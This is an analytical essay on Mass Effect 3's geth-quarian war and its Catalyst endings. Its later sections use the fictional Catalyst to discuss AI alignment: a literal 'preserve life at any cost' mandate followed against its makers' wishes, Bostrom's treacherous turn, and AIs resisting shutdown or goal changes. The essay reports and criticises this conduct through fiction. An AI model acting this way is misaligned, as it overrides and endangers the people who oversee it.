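# Mass Effect 3's Catalyst and the Destroy, Control and Synthesis endings

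## The Reaper war and the choice between geth and quarians on Rannoch

*Mass Effect 3*, a science-fiction role-playing game, completes a trilogy that began in 2007. The Canadian studio BioWare developed it, and Electronic Arts published it in March 2012. In the game's last scene, an artificial intelligence called the Catalyst explains why it has had one civilisation after another destroyed, and offers the player up to three ways to end the practice: Destroy, Control and Synthesis. Players protested against the scene. The story is also about an AI that turned against its makers while pursuing the goal they gave it.

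The player plays Commander Shepard, a human soldier, and can import a saved game into the sequel so that earlier decisions carry over. In *The 12 Best Moments In Mass Effect*, the critic Kenneth Shepard (2026) picks out a mission in the first game where the player has time to save only one of two crew members, and the survivor plays a major role in the later games. Diplomatic conduct earns Paragon points and intimidating conduct earns Renegade points. In the third game, both add to a Reputation score that unlocks more dialogue options.

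By 2186 humans share the galaxy with many other species, whose common government sits on a giant space station, the Citadel. The games call biological beings organics and machine beings, including AIs, synthetics. Every 50,000 years the Reapers, giant sentient machines, return from the space between galaxies to harvest the advanced civilisations by converting their people into new Reapers. The time between harvests is called a cycle. The Reapers built the Citadel as a trap, so that each new civilisation would settle its leaders there. They also gradually take control of their victims' minds, a process called indoctrination.

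*Mass Effect 3* opens with the Reapers' attack on Earth. Shepard's side cannot win by conventional means, so it builds the Crucible, a device that peoples from many earlier cycles helped design. Meanwhile, Shepard recruits allies, travelling on a ship whose AI, EDI, is a member of the crew. Each fleet or army that joins adds to the player's War Assets. The game multiplies the total by a readiness rating to give Effective Military Strength (EMS), so assets of 6,000 at 50% readiness give an EMS of 3,000. EMS determines which endings are available and how much damage they do. Shepard can recruit the fleets of both the quarians and the geth, who are at war with each other.

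### How the geth came to think

The quarians, an organic species, built the geth as workers. A geth is a program, and the robot bodies that Shepard fights are platforms that many programs share. According to the game's encyclopedia, reproduced on the fan-run Mass Effect Wiki, a single geth has only "rudimentary animal instincts". As more geth gather, each becomes more intelligent, and a group can reason and plan as well as any organic species. The quarians designed the programs to work more efficiently when networked. According to the game guide Fextralife, sentience slowly emerged from that feature, although no individual program was sentient.

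Legion, the geth who joins Shepard's crew in *Mass Effect 2*, is a platform housing 1,183 programs. It calls itself "we", and its programs vote on decisions. Technology columnist Eric Emin Wood, writing for people who don't play games, compares the geth mothership to a cloud server, each platform to a computer and each geth to a file.

About 300 years before the trilogy, a geth platform asked its quarian supervisor, "Do these units have a soul?" The question alarmed the quarians, who tried to shut the geth down before they could revolt. The geth resisted and won the resulting Morning War. The surviving quarians fled their home world, Rannoch, in the Migrant Fleet and have lived aboard ships ever since. Their immune systems have weakened so much that they depend on sealed suits.

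### The second war

In the first game, the geth appear only as enemies, soldiers of a Reaper named Sovereign. In the second, Legion reveals that they were a breakaway faction, which it calls the heretics. The heretics have since adapted a Reaper virus that would bring every other geth over to their side. According to dialogue recorded on the Mass Effect Wiki, Legion says the virus makes an equation return 1.33381 instead of 1.33382, which changes the conclusions of all reasoning based on it. Shepard can destroy the heretics' station or use the virus to rewrite the heretics. Legion reports that 573 of its processes favor rewriting and 571 favor destruction, and it leaves the decision to Shepard.

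Young (2015), in *Mass Effect Retrospective 21*, calls this the most interesting question in the series. One way into it is to ask whether one would sooner die or have one's convictions altered without ever knowing. Another is to ask which outcome is safer for everybody else. The decision matters again in the third game, where events run in this order:

1. The quarians launch a surprise attack to retake Rannoch.
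2. The geth, facing destruction, reach a consensus to join the Reapers for protection. The price is that the Reapers now control them.
3. Shepard boards a geth warship, frees Legion, whom the geth are holding there, and cuts off the Reapers' control signal. A second source of the signal remains on Rannoch.
4. Shepard can enter a geth server, in a mission called *Geth Fighter Squadrons*, and can search for Koris, a quarian admiral stranded on the planet.
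5. Shepard attacks the base on Rannoch and finds a Reaper inside it, which the quarian fleet kills from orbit. As it dies the Reaper defends the harvest as necessary for the preservation of organic life, a claim that the Catalyst will later spell out.

The geth are now free and nearly defenceless, and the quarian fleet resumes its attack. Legion wants to upload the Reapers' code to all geth, without the Reapers' control. According to the Mass Effect Wiki, the code improves their processing enough to give them "true intelligence". Each geth would be an individual, able to think without other geth. Legion, the first to change, begins to say "I". Wood describes the upload as freeing the geth from the Reapers, but in the wiki's account the Reaper's death has already freed them.

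Tali, a quarian engineer who has served with Shepard in all three games, begs for the upload to stop. Shepard can settle the matter in three ways.

Shepard can allow the upload and do nothing about the fleet. Legion dissolves itself to spread the code, and the upgraded geth destroy the Migrant Fleet and with it the quarian species. Tali throws herself off a cliff, and the player cannot save her. The geth join the war against the Reapers.

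Shepard can instead refuse. Legion attacks, Shepard kills it, the quarians wipe out the geth, and the quarian fleet joins the war.

Or Shepard can allow the upload and persuade the quarian admirals to hold their fire. Legion still dies, because the code can only spread if its 1,183 programs disperse, but both species survive and both fleets join the war against the Reapers. Legion asks again whether it has a soul, and Tali says yes. Afterwards, geth help build quarian settlements on Rannoch, and some run inside volunteers' suits, where they imitate mild infections to train the immune system. Players who make this peace reach the Catalyst with a possible counter-example to its claims about synthetics and organics, and their final choice decides the geth's fate a second time.

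### What peace requires

The third option appears only for players who have prepared for it, many of them without knowing that they were doing so. The wiki lists three conditions that Shepard must meet without exception:

- Shepard has at least four bars of Reputation.
- Tali and Legion are both present, which requires an imported game from *Mass Effect 2* in which both survived. In a game without an import a substitute takes Legion's place, and peace is impossible.
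- Shepard has completed *Geth Fighter Squadrons*.

Guides state the first condition slightly differently. Chard's *Complete Rannoch*, a guide to the 2021 remaster, gives the requirement as 80% of the Reputation bar, while Game Rant gives it as a Paragon or Renegade score of 75%.

Peace also depends on a points system that the game never shows to the player. The wiki, citing the official Prima guide, lists seven available points, of which peace requires five. Three of the five items that earn points refer to events in *Mass Effect 2*: the decision about the heretics, a trial at which the quarian admirals accuse Tali of smuggling live geth into the fleet, and a quarrel after Tali catches Legion sending the fleet's secrets to the geth. The evidence that would clear Tali at the trial incriminates her dead father, who had been experimenting on geth. According to the wiki, Shepard earns the trial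 points only by saving her from exile without using that evidence, but according to Game Rant, any acquittal is enough.

Here are two players who meet all three fixed conditions. Both rewrote the heretics.

| What Shepard did | Points available | Player A | Player B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyed the heretics | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Saved Tali from exile without the evidence | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Made peace between Tali and Legion in their quarrel | 1 | 1 | 0 |
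| Completed the search for Admiral Koris | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Saved Koris himself | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **7** | **5** | **4** |

Player A can stop the war, but Player B must choose which species dies. Player B lacked the Paragon or Renegade score to settle the quarrel between Tali and Legion and took Tali's side, then won back Legion's loyalty by telling it that this had been a lie to keep Tali happy. Both companions are alive, loyal and on Rannoch, but a later reconciliation does not count toward peace, and Player B has already collected every point that *Mass Effect 3* offers.

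Destroying the heretics makes peace easier, although it is the more violent option. Legion reports that the geth found it harder to agree on joining the Reapers with the heretics gone. The geth are also weaker, and quarian losses are lower. Rewriting the heretics returns them to the geth population and raises the geth fleet's War Asset value to 450, compared with 150 if Shepard destroyed them. The quarians' assets shift by the same amount in the opposite direction, so a player who makes peace ends with the same total either way. Peace doesn't require destroying the heretics, as Player A shows. In *Re*, a reply on Electronic Arts' forum to a question about the remaster, DocTheGamer confirms that this still holds there.

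BioWare has twice published figures on which side players saved. In 2013, Petitte's *Mass Effect 3 by the numbers* reported that 37% had saved the geth, 27% the quarians and 36% both. For the remaster, *Mass Effect Legendary Edition*, AIPT (2021) reports that 80% of players made peace, 11% chose the geth and 9% chose the quarians. Kotaku Australia puts the quarian figure at 8% and notes that the data do not separate newcomers from people who had played the trilogy many times.

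That limitation makes it hard to tell whether the rise in peace reflects a change in players' sympathies. The remaster includes all three games, so far more players probably had a *Mass Effect 2* save to import, and guides to the hidden points had been available for years. BioWare's 2021 figures also show that 96% of players won Tali a pardon at her trial, which is worth two of the five points, according to Game Rant. The 2013 split is not a clear measure of sympathy either, because it mixes players who preferred one side with players who wanted peace but did not qualify.

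### Who is responsible for the war

The trilogy first tells this history from the quarian side, through Tali, and most of the case against the quarians comes later, from Legion and the geth's own records. An essay in Christ and Pop Culture (2021) argues at length that the quarians' fault was fear and bigotry, and rejects the more familiar reading in which a species is punished for the pride of creating artificial minds. The geth turned violent only once their survival was at stake, and did not pursue the quarians who fled. Three centuries later, they still keep recordings of the quarians who tried to protect them. They have also repaired much of the war damage on Rannoch, though they do not need its air. Legion says "The Geth cannot solve for peace alone" and believes each side has to complete its half of the equation.

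This account is persuasive about how both wars began. The quarians struck first each time, the second time after three centuries of geth restraint. It is less persuasive about everything the geth did afterwards. The heretics joined Sovereign of their own accord and slaughtered human colonists. The main body of the geth later turned to the Reapers too, by consensus, knowing what the Reapers do to organic species. They were desperate, and they are hardly responsible for what they did under Reaper control, but they had already chosen to accept that control. If Shepard allows the upload and fails to stop the fleet, the geth kill all the quarians, whom they had let go after the first war.

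Shepard is also partly responsible. In two of the three outcomes, a species dies because of an order Shepard gave or withheld. Whether the third is available depends on how Shepard treated both peoples over two games.

In April 2018, Wood heard David Hanson, whose company built the talking robot Sophia, tell a conference in Ontario that keeping intelligent machines as "captive servants" would not lead to a good relationship, and that people should raise them within the human family. Wood found the speech terrifying, although he had embraced the same message a month earlier while replaying *Mass Effect*. He does not explain the difference, but one explanation is that it is unclear whether Sophia is conscious, while a player who has spent two games with Legion has little reason to doubt that Legion is.

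### Whether the geth had to become like people

Not every player accepted even that. In *A Matter of Life and Geth*, Young includes a comment from a reader who considers the geth machines, no more alive than his computer, because software dictates what they do. He would presumably say the same of geth with upgraded software.

People who like the geth have a more awkward objection. Young suggests that players took to Legion partly because it is a rare science-fiction robot without "Pinocchio Syndrome", the longing to be human. He was writing about *Mass Effect 2*, and this report extends his remark to Rannoch, but the third game fares badly by that standard. In the second game, the geth want to build one enormous structure to house all their programs together, so that no geth would ever be alone. In the third, Legion dies to make each of them complete by itself. When Tali gives her answer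 about the soul, Legion has already become an individual and can accept her friendship. The upload happens in both outcomes in which the geth survive, so the player cannot save them as they were.

The objection is correct about the scene but overstated for the story as a whole. Most of the reasons for taking the geth's side, such as their restraint in the first war and their care for Rannoch, date from when they could think only in groups. Shepard also has to decide whether they deserve to live before the code has spread. But the objection does show that the writers did not think those reasons were enough for the climax, so they gave Legion a human "I" and a human death.

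Young sees a less flattering resemblance between the geth and organics, which starts earlier, with the heretics' virus. Until then, the two geth factions had disagreed peacefully and kept apart. Whether Shepard destroys the heretics or rewrites them, Shepard settles the dispute for the geth by force, as organics settle theirs.

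## The Catalyst's goal and the reasoning behind the harvest

The Reaper that dies on Rannoch asserts that the harvest preserves organic life, but doesn't explain how. The explanation comes in the last scene, from the Catalyst, which controls the Reapers. BioWare published it in three instalments, all in 2012:

- The original game, in March, contained the core of the argument. Synthetics always rebel against the organics who create them, and without the Reapers they would destroy all organic life. The Reapers therefore harvest advanced civilisations and leave younger species alone.
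- The Extended Cut, a free add-on, lengthened the conversation on 26 June. According to Engadget's *Documenting the changes in Mass Effect 3's Extended Cut DLC* (2012), it gave players three new dialogue options, about the Catalyst itself, the Reapers and the Crucible. The Catalyst now says outright that it is an AI and that its makers wanted it to bring peace between organics and synthetics.
- *Leviathan*, an add-on released on 28 August, introduced the makers and their version of events. Players who complete it also hear a few extra lines from the Catalyst.

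Fans have transcribed the Catalyst's conversation from *Mass Effect 3* with the Extended Cut installed, and its makers' conversation from *Mass Effect 3 (Leviathan DLC)*. The Catalyst transcript does not mark which lines date from the March release and which from June, and Fextralife's *Extended Cut* notes that BioWare altered some of the original dialogue. The dates given here therefore rely on Engadget's list and on what players already knew that spring. Playthroughline's *Script* (2012), a blog post of 1 April, already describes a Catalyst that harvests organics to save them from their own machines.

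### From the thrall species to the first harvest

Before the first cycle, the Leviathans, huge sea creatures who could control other minds, ruled the galaxy's other species as thralls. The thralls served them and received care in return, but they kept building machines that destroyed them. The Leviathan whom Shepard finds on an ocean floor describes this as a problem for the rulers, because "tribute does not flow from a dead race."

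To solve this problem, the Leviathans built an intelligence with a mandate to "preserve life at any cost". The Intelligence, as the add-on calls the Catalyst, studied how civilisations develop. It needed physical data from living things, so it created an army of pawns to search the galaxy for them. Once the Intelligence had found its solution, its army turned on the Leviathans without warning. It made the first Reaper, Harbinger, from the Leviathans, and every later Reaper has their shape.

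A few Leviathans escaped. They and their descendants hid for cycle after cycle, using thralls to remove traces of themselves. The Intelligence had the Reapers build the mass relays, the network through which ships cross the galaxy, so that civilisations would be ready for harvest sooner. The Leviathan describes the galaxy as an experiment that will continue until the Intelligence finds what it is looking for.

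In the Catalyst's account from the Extended Cut, the harvest was a fallback after earlier attempts that the Leviathan leaves out. The Catalyst first oversaw relations between organics and synthetics and tried to establish a connection between them, but these efforts always ended in conflict. It also tried something close to merging the two kinds of life, which failed because organics were not ready.

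### Preserving life or keeping the peace

The two accounts also differ about the Intelligence's mandate. The Leviathan says its one purpose is to preserve life. The Catalyst says its makers created it as a catalyst for peace between organics and synthetics. Fans found part of the *Leviathan* script in the Extended Cut's files within a day of the Extended Cut's release, so BioWare was working on both versions at about the same time.

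The simplest way to reconcile the Catalyst's version of its mandate, to make peace, with the Leviathans' version, to preserve life, is to treat peace as a means. Machines were killing the thralls, so an AI that had to keep the thralls alive had to deal with the machines. But the two goals can conflict. An AI whose goal is peace should not start a war every 50,000 years, and Shepard can object that the Reapers are fighting one now. The Catalyst replies that a fire is not at war when it burns. If storage inside a Reaper counts as preservation, an AI whose goal is to preserve life would not need that defense. Peace on Rannoch would satisfy the Catalyst's version for as long as it lasted, but would satisfy the Leviathans' version only if it kept life safe.

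The Leviathans' wording of the instruction more closely matches what the Catalyst does. It is also the only version from those who gave the instruction, although they have good reason to present what followed as a betrayal.

### The argument for the harvest

Put together from the original scene and the Extended Cut, the Catalyst's argument runs as follows:

1. Organics build synthetics to improve their own lives.
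2. The improvements stay limited unless organics let the synthetics evolve.
3. Synthetics that evolve surpass their creators, and conflict inevitably follows.
4. If nobody intervenes, synthetics will destroy all organics, including species that have built no machines.
5. Only advanced civilisations can build such synthetics.
6. The Reapers can remove an advanced civilisation in time, store it in Reaper form and leave younger species to develop.
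7. Every gentler method has failed.

Conclusion: the Reapers must harvest the advanced civilisations of every cycle.

The fifth premise is unstated, but without it there would be no reason to spare younger species. The original game, released in March, contained the fourth and sixth premises, which offered a prediction and a policy. In June, the Extended Cut added the first three and the seventh, which gave a reason to believe the prediction.

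The blogger Athena defends part of this reasoning in a 2017 post on Ambigaming Corner, *Why the Catalyst Was Right*. Athena finds the same pattern throughout literature, from the Olympian gods who overthrew the Titans to Frankenstein's creature, and concludes that the new always overtakes the old. The Catalyst, which destroyed its own creators, is itself an example. But being overtaken is much milder than extinction, and in the comments Athena rejects the idea that creations have to destroy their creators. Stories about rebellious creations are also better evidence of what people fear than of what machines would do.

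### Objections and replies

Shepard immediately objects that the plan seems self-defeating, since the Reapers are machines that kill organics to stop machines from killing organics. The Catalyst answers that organic life survives because it harvests only the advanced civilisations and spares the young ones, as it spared humanity last time.

This removes the contradiction, because sacrificing some organics to save the rest can be a consistent policy, however cruel. It doesn't depend on the claim that people live on inside Reapers. One of Athena's readers disputes that claim, pointing out that the human Reaper in *Mass Effect 2* looks roughly human but has none of humanity's character. Even if the harvest killed everybody it reached, each cycle would still give new species thousands of years of life that they wouldn't have in a galaxy without organics. The policy does depend on the prediction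 that machines would otherwise destroy everyone.

The Catalyst does not explain why the Reapers harvest the organics who build synthetics instead of destroying the synthetics. In *Synthetics vs. Organics, the Catalyst, and Endings (Spoilers)*, written before the Extended Cut, Giant Bomb user theHT suggested that the Catalyst is probably synthetic itself, so a purge of all synthetics would include it and leave later generations unprotected. This would explain why the Reapers avoid a total purge, but not why a fleet that can defeat every civilisation in the galaxy could not destroy hostile machines as they appear and leave everyone else alone.

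Players who made peace on Rannoch have a different objection, which is that the geth and EDI are counter-examples to the Catalyst's claims. Windows Central's *Mass Effect 3's ending revisited* criticizes the original ending because Shepard accepts those claims without protest, despite both examples. A contributor to TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki, adds that every other violent AI in the series turned violent because frightened organics struck first. The heretic geth are an exception, but they were following a Reaper, so the Catalyst's own side encouraged the kind of conflict it claims to prevent.

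The Catalyst never mentions Rannoch. Its closest reply is that peace would not last if Shepard destroyed the Reapers, because the next generation would build new synthetics and the chaos would return. Applied to Rannoch, this would mean that organics and synthetics can live together for a time but not permanently. A truce made during a war against a common enemy cannot disprove that. But if no peace could ever disprove it, because any peace might later break down, then the Catalyst cannot have learned it by studying civilisations.

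Athena offers a rival explanation for the rebellions, that the oppressed rebel against their oppressors. The geth fought when the quarians tried to destroy them, and helped the quarians once given freedom and respect. If that is right, organics can prevent the conflict by treating synthetics as equals. The Catalyst's earliest evidence cannot rule this out, because it came from a galaxy where the Leviathans had turned every species they met into tools and nobody had much experience of treating others as equals.

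The last objection is that each harvest destroys the evidence that could prove the Catalyst wrong. Another of Athena's readers points out that nobody has ever seen synthetics destroy all organic life, so the Catalyst is presenting an assumption as a fact. Since the Reapers always arrive first, nobody can observe what would have happened without them. If the harvest had come at any time in the three centuries between the Morning War and the peace on Rannoch, the Catalyst would have counted one more rebellion, and the peace would never have happened. The cycles are also not independent tests, because each civilisation develops around the same Reaper technology.

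The Catalyst could reply that its best evidence is older than the harvest. Machines had already destroyed one thrall species after another, and its own attempts at mediation had failed. It could also argue against running the missing experiment because, if the prediction is correct, one failure would leave no organics to learn from it. These are reasonable arguments for caution, but they don't justify the word "inevitable". The Catalyst could also be cautious by keeping watch and intervening late. The older evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the machines destroyed the species that had built them, while the Leviathans survived every one of those disasters. The Leviathans came close to extinction only after they built the Catalyst to prevent such disasters.

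### The Catalyst as a misaligned AI

The Catalyst's goal may be a bigger problem than its reasoning. theHT, who knew only the original ending, called the Catalyst "a classic case" of an AI that protects life by destroying it. One of theHT's two guesses about its origin was that it had killed its makers while following a general directive to protect organics. *Leviathan* nearly confirmed that guess a few months later. In *AI Alignment Problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Tawsif Ahmed uses the trilogy to introduce the problem of making an AI's goals match what people want. Ahmed compares the Leviathans' creation to an imagined AI whose task is to make humans smile.

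The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses a version of that example in *Superintelligence* (2014), under the name perverse instantiation. EA Forum's *Perverse instantiation* defines the term as satisfying an AI's goals in ways contrary to its programmers' intentions. John Danaher explains how it happens in a summary for the think tank IEET. Programmers who tell an AI to make people smile probably imagine it telling jokes, but the AI may find it more efficient to paralyse everyone's facial muscles in a permanent smile. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with those muscles, it can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. People rule out such methods without noticing, and an AI may not share their habits of thought.

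An intelligent AI whose goal is to make people smile might well know what its programmers meant, but doing what they meant is a different goal. Katja Grace discusses this point in *Superintelligence 12*, her notes for a reading group on the book *Superintelligence*. She traces the idea back to genies, King Midas and *With Folded Hands*, a story from 1947. BioWare did not take the idea from the book, which came out two years after *Mass Effect 3*.

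None of these writers compares the smiling example with the Leviathans' mandate point by point, but the two match closely:

| | The smiling example | The Catalyst |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Make people smile | Preserve life at any cost |
| What the makers took for granted | People smile because something pleases them | The thralls go on living and paying tribute, and the Leviathans go on ruling |
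| What the AI does | Paralyses people's faces | Turns civilisations into Reapers, starting with its makers |
| How that meets the instruction | Everyone is smiling | The Reapers store old life, and new life can develop |
| What it makes of its makers' wishes | It may understand them but has no goal of following them | "They did not approve, but it was the only solution" |

The mandate did not define preservation or exempt the Leviathans, so the Intelligence could count storage in a machine as preservation and sacrifice its own makers. The words "at any cost" made both omissions worse because they ruled out any objection to the harm involved. Only players of *Leviathan* hear the Catalyst say that its makers failed to understand that they were part of the problem.

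This reading also helps reconcile two of the Leviathan's statements. The Leviathan says that the Intelligence betrayed its makers, but when Shepard calls the machine a mistake, the Leviathan answers that there was no mistake and that the Intelligence still serves its purpose. Both can be true if the Intelligence betrayed what the Leviathans wanted while carrying out what they had specified.

Shepard asks the Leviathan why its species built a thinking machine after watching such machines destroy other species. It replies that every creature and planet the Leviathans discovered had become their tool, and they expected the Intelligence to be another. They thought the earlier disasters were something that happened to lesser species, who could not be protected from themselves, and did not realize they were about to make the same mistake.

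The Intelligence gave the Leviathans no reason to doubt it. Its army gathered data until the day it attacked. Bostrom warns of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI appears cooperative until it is strong enough that its makers can no longer stop it. The Leviathan's account fits that pattern, but it does not show that the Intelligence was pretending to cooperate. The Intelligence may have reached its solution only when the data were complete, then acted at once.

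### Where the comparison breaks down

Bostrom's example starts from a kind intention, but the Leviathans wanted living subjects because dead ones could not provide tribute. Even an Intelligence that did exactly what they meant would have kept the thralls alive and in servitude. Superjump's *Superintelligence, Black Seas of Infinity, and Mass Effect* misses this when it describes the relationship between the Leviathans and their thralls as a symbiosis that benefits both sides. That makes the story a neater parable about good intentions going wrong, but the Leviathan in the game speaks of thralls, tools and servants.

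Superjump also calls the Reapers the games' version of Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an AI that turns the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. The essay is right that the Reapers pursue their purpose with no concern for the people in the way, and it fairly criticises Sovereign for spoiling the effect by belittling Shepard like an ordinary villain. But Bostrom uses the paperclip example for a more specific failure, infrastructure profusion, in which an AI takes over ever more resources to serve a modest goal. The Reapers instead withdraw between harvests and leave most of the galaxy to whoever evolves next.

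A larger difficulty is that the Catalyst admits its solution will no longer work and lets Shepard choose a new one, whereas Bostrom's AI would try to stop its programmers from shutting it down or changing its goal. Playthroughline favoured a fan theory from TV Tropes that would explain the Catalyst's behaviour. In this theory, the Catalyst suspected that its logic was flawed, so it planted the plans for the Crucible in every cycle as a test. The Extended Cut ruled this out three months later, when the Catalyst said it believed it had eradicated the design.

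The Catalyst's surrender is also only partial, because it gives up the harvest, its method, but immediately asks for a new solution to the same problem. It says that the Crucible changed it, which supports theHT's suggestion that the device may work partly by altering the Catalyst's programming. If so, the Catalyst gives way because of what organics built, and its behaviour before the Crucible docked, when it let nobody change its course, is the better test of the comparison.

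The Catalyst fits Bostrom's example least well on the facts. The AI in that example is right that paralysing people's faces can make them smile, whereas the Catalyst may be wrong that synthetics would destroy all organics. If it is wrong, the harvest fails even by the mandate's own wording, because it kills whole civilisations to prevent something that would not have happened. Evidence might have corrected that error if the Reapers had ever let a cycle run its course. If the prediction was true, evidence would not have saved the Leviathans. The Catalyst knew that they did not approve, and its mandate did not require their approval.

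## What Destroy, Control, Synthesis and refusal do, and what they cost

The Catalyst cannot carry out a new solution itself, so Shepard, who is close to death, must decide. It describes the Crucible as little more than a power source, but when connected to the Citadel and the mass relays, the device can send a wave of energy through the whole galaxy. Shepard chooses what the wave will do. Shepard can shoot a structure on the right to destroy the Reapers, grasp two beams of energy on the left to take control of them, or jump into a larger beam straight ahead to merge organic and synthetic life. Since the Extended Cut, Shepard can also refuse to use the Crucible. The remaster includes the Extended Cut, and Windows Central notes that players cannot choose the original ending instead.

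### How preparation limits the choice

A player with a very low EMS gets only one way to use the Crucible. It is Destroy if they destroyed the Collector Base, a station belonging to servants of the Reapers, at the end of *Mass Effect 2*, and Control if they kept it. RPG Site's *Mass Effect 3 Endings guide* lists the thresholds for each version of the game. The remaster has no readiness rating, so it uses total War Assets instead of EMS.

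| What the player gets | 2012 game with Extended Cut (EMS) | Legendary Edition (total War Assets) |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy or Control, but not both | Below 1,600 | Below 3,200 |
| Both, with heavy damage | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Little damage from one of the two | 2,350 | 4,200 |
| Little damage from either | 2,650 | 5,200 |
| Synthesis as well | 2,800 | 6,200 |
| A chance for Shepard to survive Destroy | 3,100 | 7,400 (certain at 7,800) |

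For the 2012 game, Fextralife and Gamer Guides give the same last two figures but put the second option at 1,750. RPG Site gives 1,750 for the game without the Extended Cut, so the other guides may be using an older number. RPG Site says the less damaging option at 2,350 is the one that matches the player's decision about the Collector Base, while Fextralife says it is always Control.

The guides to the remaster differ much more. GamesRadar+'s *Mass Effect 3 endings and how to get the best ending* and Chard (2021), in *Effective Military Strength*, give the 2012 figures. These are probably wrong for the remaster, because they depend on a readiness rating it no longer has. Screen Rant and a reply to NixyCRO on Electronic Arts' forum support RPG Site's 7,800.

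The higher requirements do not make the remaster much harder. The fan guide *List of war assets in ME3 and how to get them* lists about 7,430 assets for the 2012 campaign. At the default readiness of 50%, Synthesis required 5,600 of them, or 75%. The remaster offers roughly 8,500, according to the forum reply, and Synthesis requires 6,200 of them, or 73%.

### Destroy

Destroy sends out a wave that kills the Reapers, as Shepard's allies intended, and vaporises the husks, the Reapers' foot soldiers. While the Catalyst describes this option, the game shows Admiral David Anderson, Shepard's mentor, firing the shot that triggers it. The Catalyst warns that the Crucible will not discriminate between synthetics, and EDI and the geth die however high the player's EMS is.

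What happens to everyone else depends on how well Shepard has prepared. In *Mass Effect 3*, the Catalyst tells a badly prepared Shepard that few organics will survive the blast and that the relays will be beyond repair, but tells a well-prepared one that the survivors should have little difficulty repairing the damage. Admiral Hackett narrates the epilogue, in which people rebuild the relays and the crew of Shepard's ship, the Normandy, adds Shepard's name to a memorial wall. Shepard survives only in this ending, and only if the preparation score is high enough. In that case, the crew does not put the name up, and the last shot shows Shepard taking a breath in the rubble.

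Destroy appeals because nobody has to trust the Reapers, or a new master of the Reapers, ever again. Overthinking It's *Mass Effect 3 and the Ethics of Revolutionary Choices* defends such ruinous choices by imagining a button that kills a billion people to save humanity from extinction. The essay argues that ordinary morality gives little guidance there, and that when a system causes the harm, the only solution is to smash it. But the essay is about the original ending, where that system was the Reapers' relay network. The geth were not part of the network, and Destroy kills them because they are synthetic.

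The losses from Destroy depend partly on how the war on Rannoch ended. If the quarians wiped out the geth, there are no geth left to kill. If Shepard made peace, Destroy kills a people Shepard had just saved. If Shepard let the geth destroy the quarians, Destroy leaves both species extinct. Destroy also kills the civilisations the Reapers harvested, if the Catalyst is right that the Reapers preserve them.

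The Catalyst objects that the peace would not last. That objection matters only if its disputed prediction is true, but Destroy makes the prediction harder to disprove because it wipes out the synthetics who had made peace.

### Control

In Control, the Crucible dissolves Shepard's body, and Shepard's thoughts and memories take the Catalyst's place. The Reapers stop fighting and withdraw, then help repair the relays. The geth and EDI survive. The Illusive Man, leader of the human organisation Cerberus, had argued for this course. The Catalyst says he was right that someone could control the Reapers, but that he could never have done it because they already controlled him.

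The new ruler narrates the epilogue, and its plans for the Reapers differ depending on whether the player was mostly Paragon or Renegade. This ruler may no longer be Shepard. The Catalyst says that Shepard will die and lose all connection to humanity, but will still think and remember. A Siliconera writer noticed that the narrator talks about Shepard's old life as something separate, and worries that it could lose touch with people or eventually restart the cycle.

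Control spares the most people without altering them. It might also achieve what Destroy does with less harm, since the Catalyst promises that the Reapers will obey any order, which should include an order to destroy themselves. In the epilogue, however, Shepard keeps the Reapers.

Nobody can remove or overrule this ruler, just as the Leviathans could not remove or overrule the Intelligence once it had its army. A player who has guided Shepard through three games may trust Shepard's character, but the galaxy's other inhabitants have no such assurance. The two versions of the narration show how much depends on one person's temperament.

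### Synthesis

Synthesis breaks Shepard down and spreads Shepard's "organic energy" through the galaxy, combining all life into what the Catalyst calls a new DNA. Organics integrate fully with technology, and synthetics gain an understanding of organics. The husks stop attacking, and the Reapers stop the harvest, rebuild the relays and share the knowledge of the civilisations they took. EDI narrates the ending, and after the Normandy crash-lands she embraces its pilot, Joker.

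Saren, the villain of the first game, is the precedent for this course. He served Sovereign and carried Reaper implants. The fan index *Transcriptions of in-game Mass Effect Trilogy Conversations* (2020) lists his dialogue as a source on both indoctrination and Synthesis.

On the Catalyst's account, Synthesis has the best results of the four. Only Shepard dies, and the war between organics and synthetics cannot resume because neither exists separately any more. But this assumes that the difference between organics and synthetics caused their wars. The quarians attacked the geth out of fear, and organics in these games also fight one another. People who are part machine could still fear each other and presumably build new machines.

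The moral objection to Synthesis is that Shepard alters every living thing without asking. The Catalyst comes close to making this objection itself when it says that nobody can force Synthesis, but it then tells Shepard, "You are ready", which treats one person's readiness as everyone's. When Shepard hesitates to decide for the whole galaxy, the Catalyst points out that Shepard already has synthetic implants, but these don't show what anyone else would accept.

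An emergency sometimes excuses acting without consent, as when a surgeon operates on an unconscious patient. That defence is weak for Synthesis because any player who meets its threshold can also choose Control, which stops the Reapers without altering other people's bodies.

### Refusal

Shepard can reject the options in words or by shooting at the Catalyst. In the spoken version, Shepard says all people have the right to choose their own fate and promises to "die free". The Catalyst answers, "So be it. The cycle continues." The Crucible does not fire. The Reapers harvest the advanced civilisations, including Shepard's allies, and the geth and EDI are also lost.

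No earlier character argues for refusal, but Liara T'Soni, an archaeologist in Shepard's crew, has prepared for defeat by burying capsules containing records of the war and blueprints of the Crucible on several planets. In the epilogue to *Mass Effect 3*, about 50,000 years later, one of her recordings plays in an underground chamber. After the credits, a storyteller from another species tells a child that their people have peace because of those records.

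By refusing, Shepard avoids killing the geth, ruling the Reapers or rewriting everybody's body, but still decides for everyone, since the people who die in the harvest have no say either. Refusal may also only delay the choice. The epilogue never explains how the next cycle stopped the Reapers, but if its people used Liara's blueprints, one of them may have had to make the choice that Shepard refused to make.

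In a comment at Overthinking It, a reader complains that BioWare gave refusal no narrative weight and ended the game with the equivalent of "I told you so." The complaint has some merit. Shepard gets a good speech, but players then see very little of what was lost by standing on principle.

### A choice with no right answer

Chris Hepler, who wrote EDI's part in the third game, told TheGamer in 2021 that none of the three options was perfectly moral or right for everyone, and he thought that part of the ending worked. He objected that Destroy may not solve the problem of AI and organics, that Control rewards the Reapers, and that Synthesis violates the bodily autonomy of the entire galaxy.

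Hepler was less happy with the "space magic" that makes the options possible. He had wanted the Crucible to use the strong nuclear force to destroy anything containing heavy metals and any living tissue nearby. This would have killed the Reapers without harming civilians at a safe distance. Shepard would have died because of their implants, and TheGamer's article raises the question of what would have happened to EDI. The project's leaders approved the three options before Hepler could pitch his idea.

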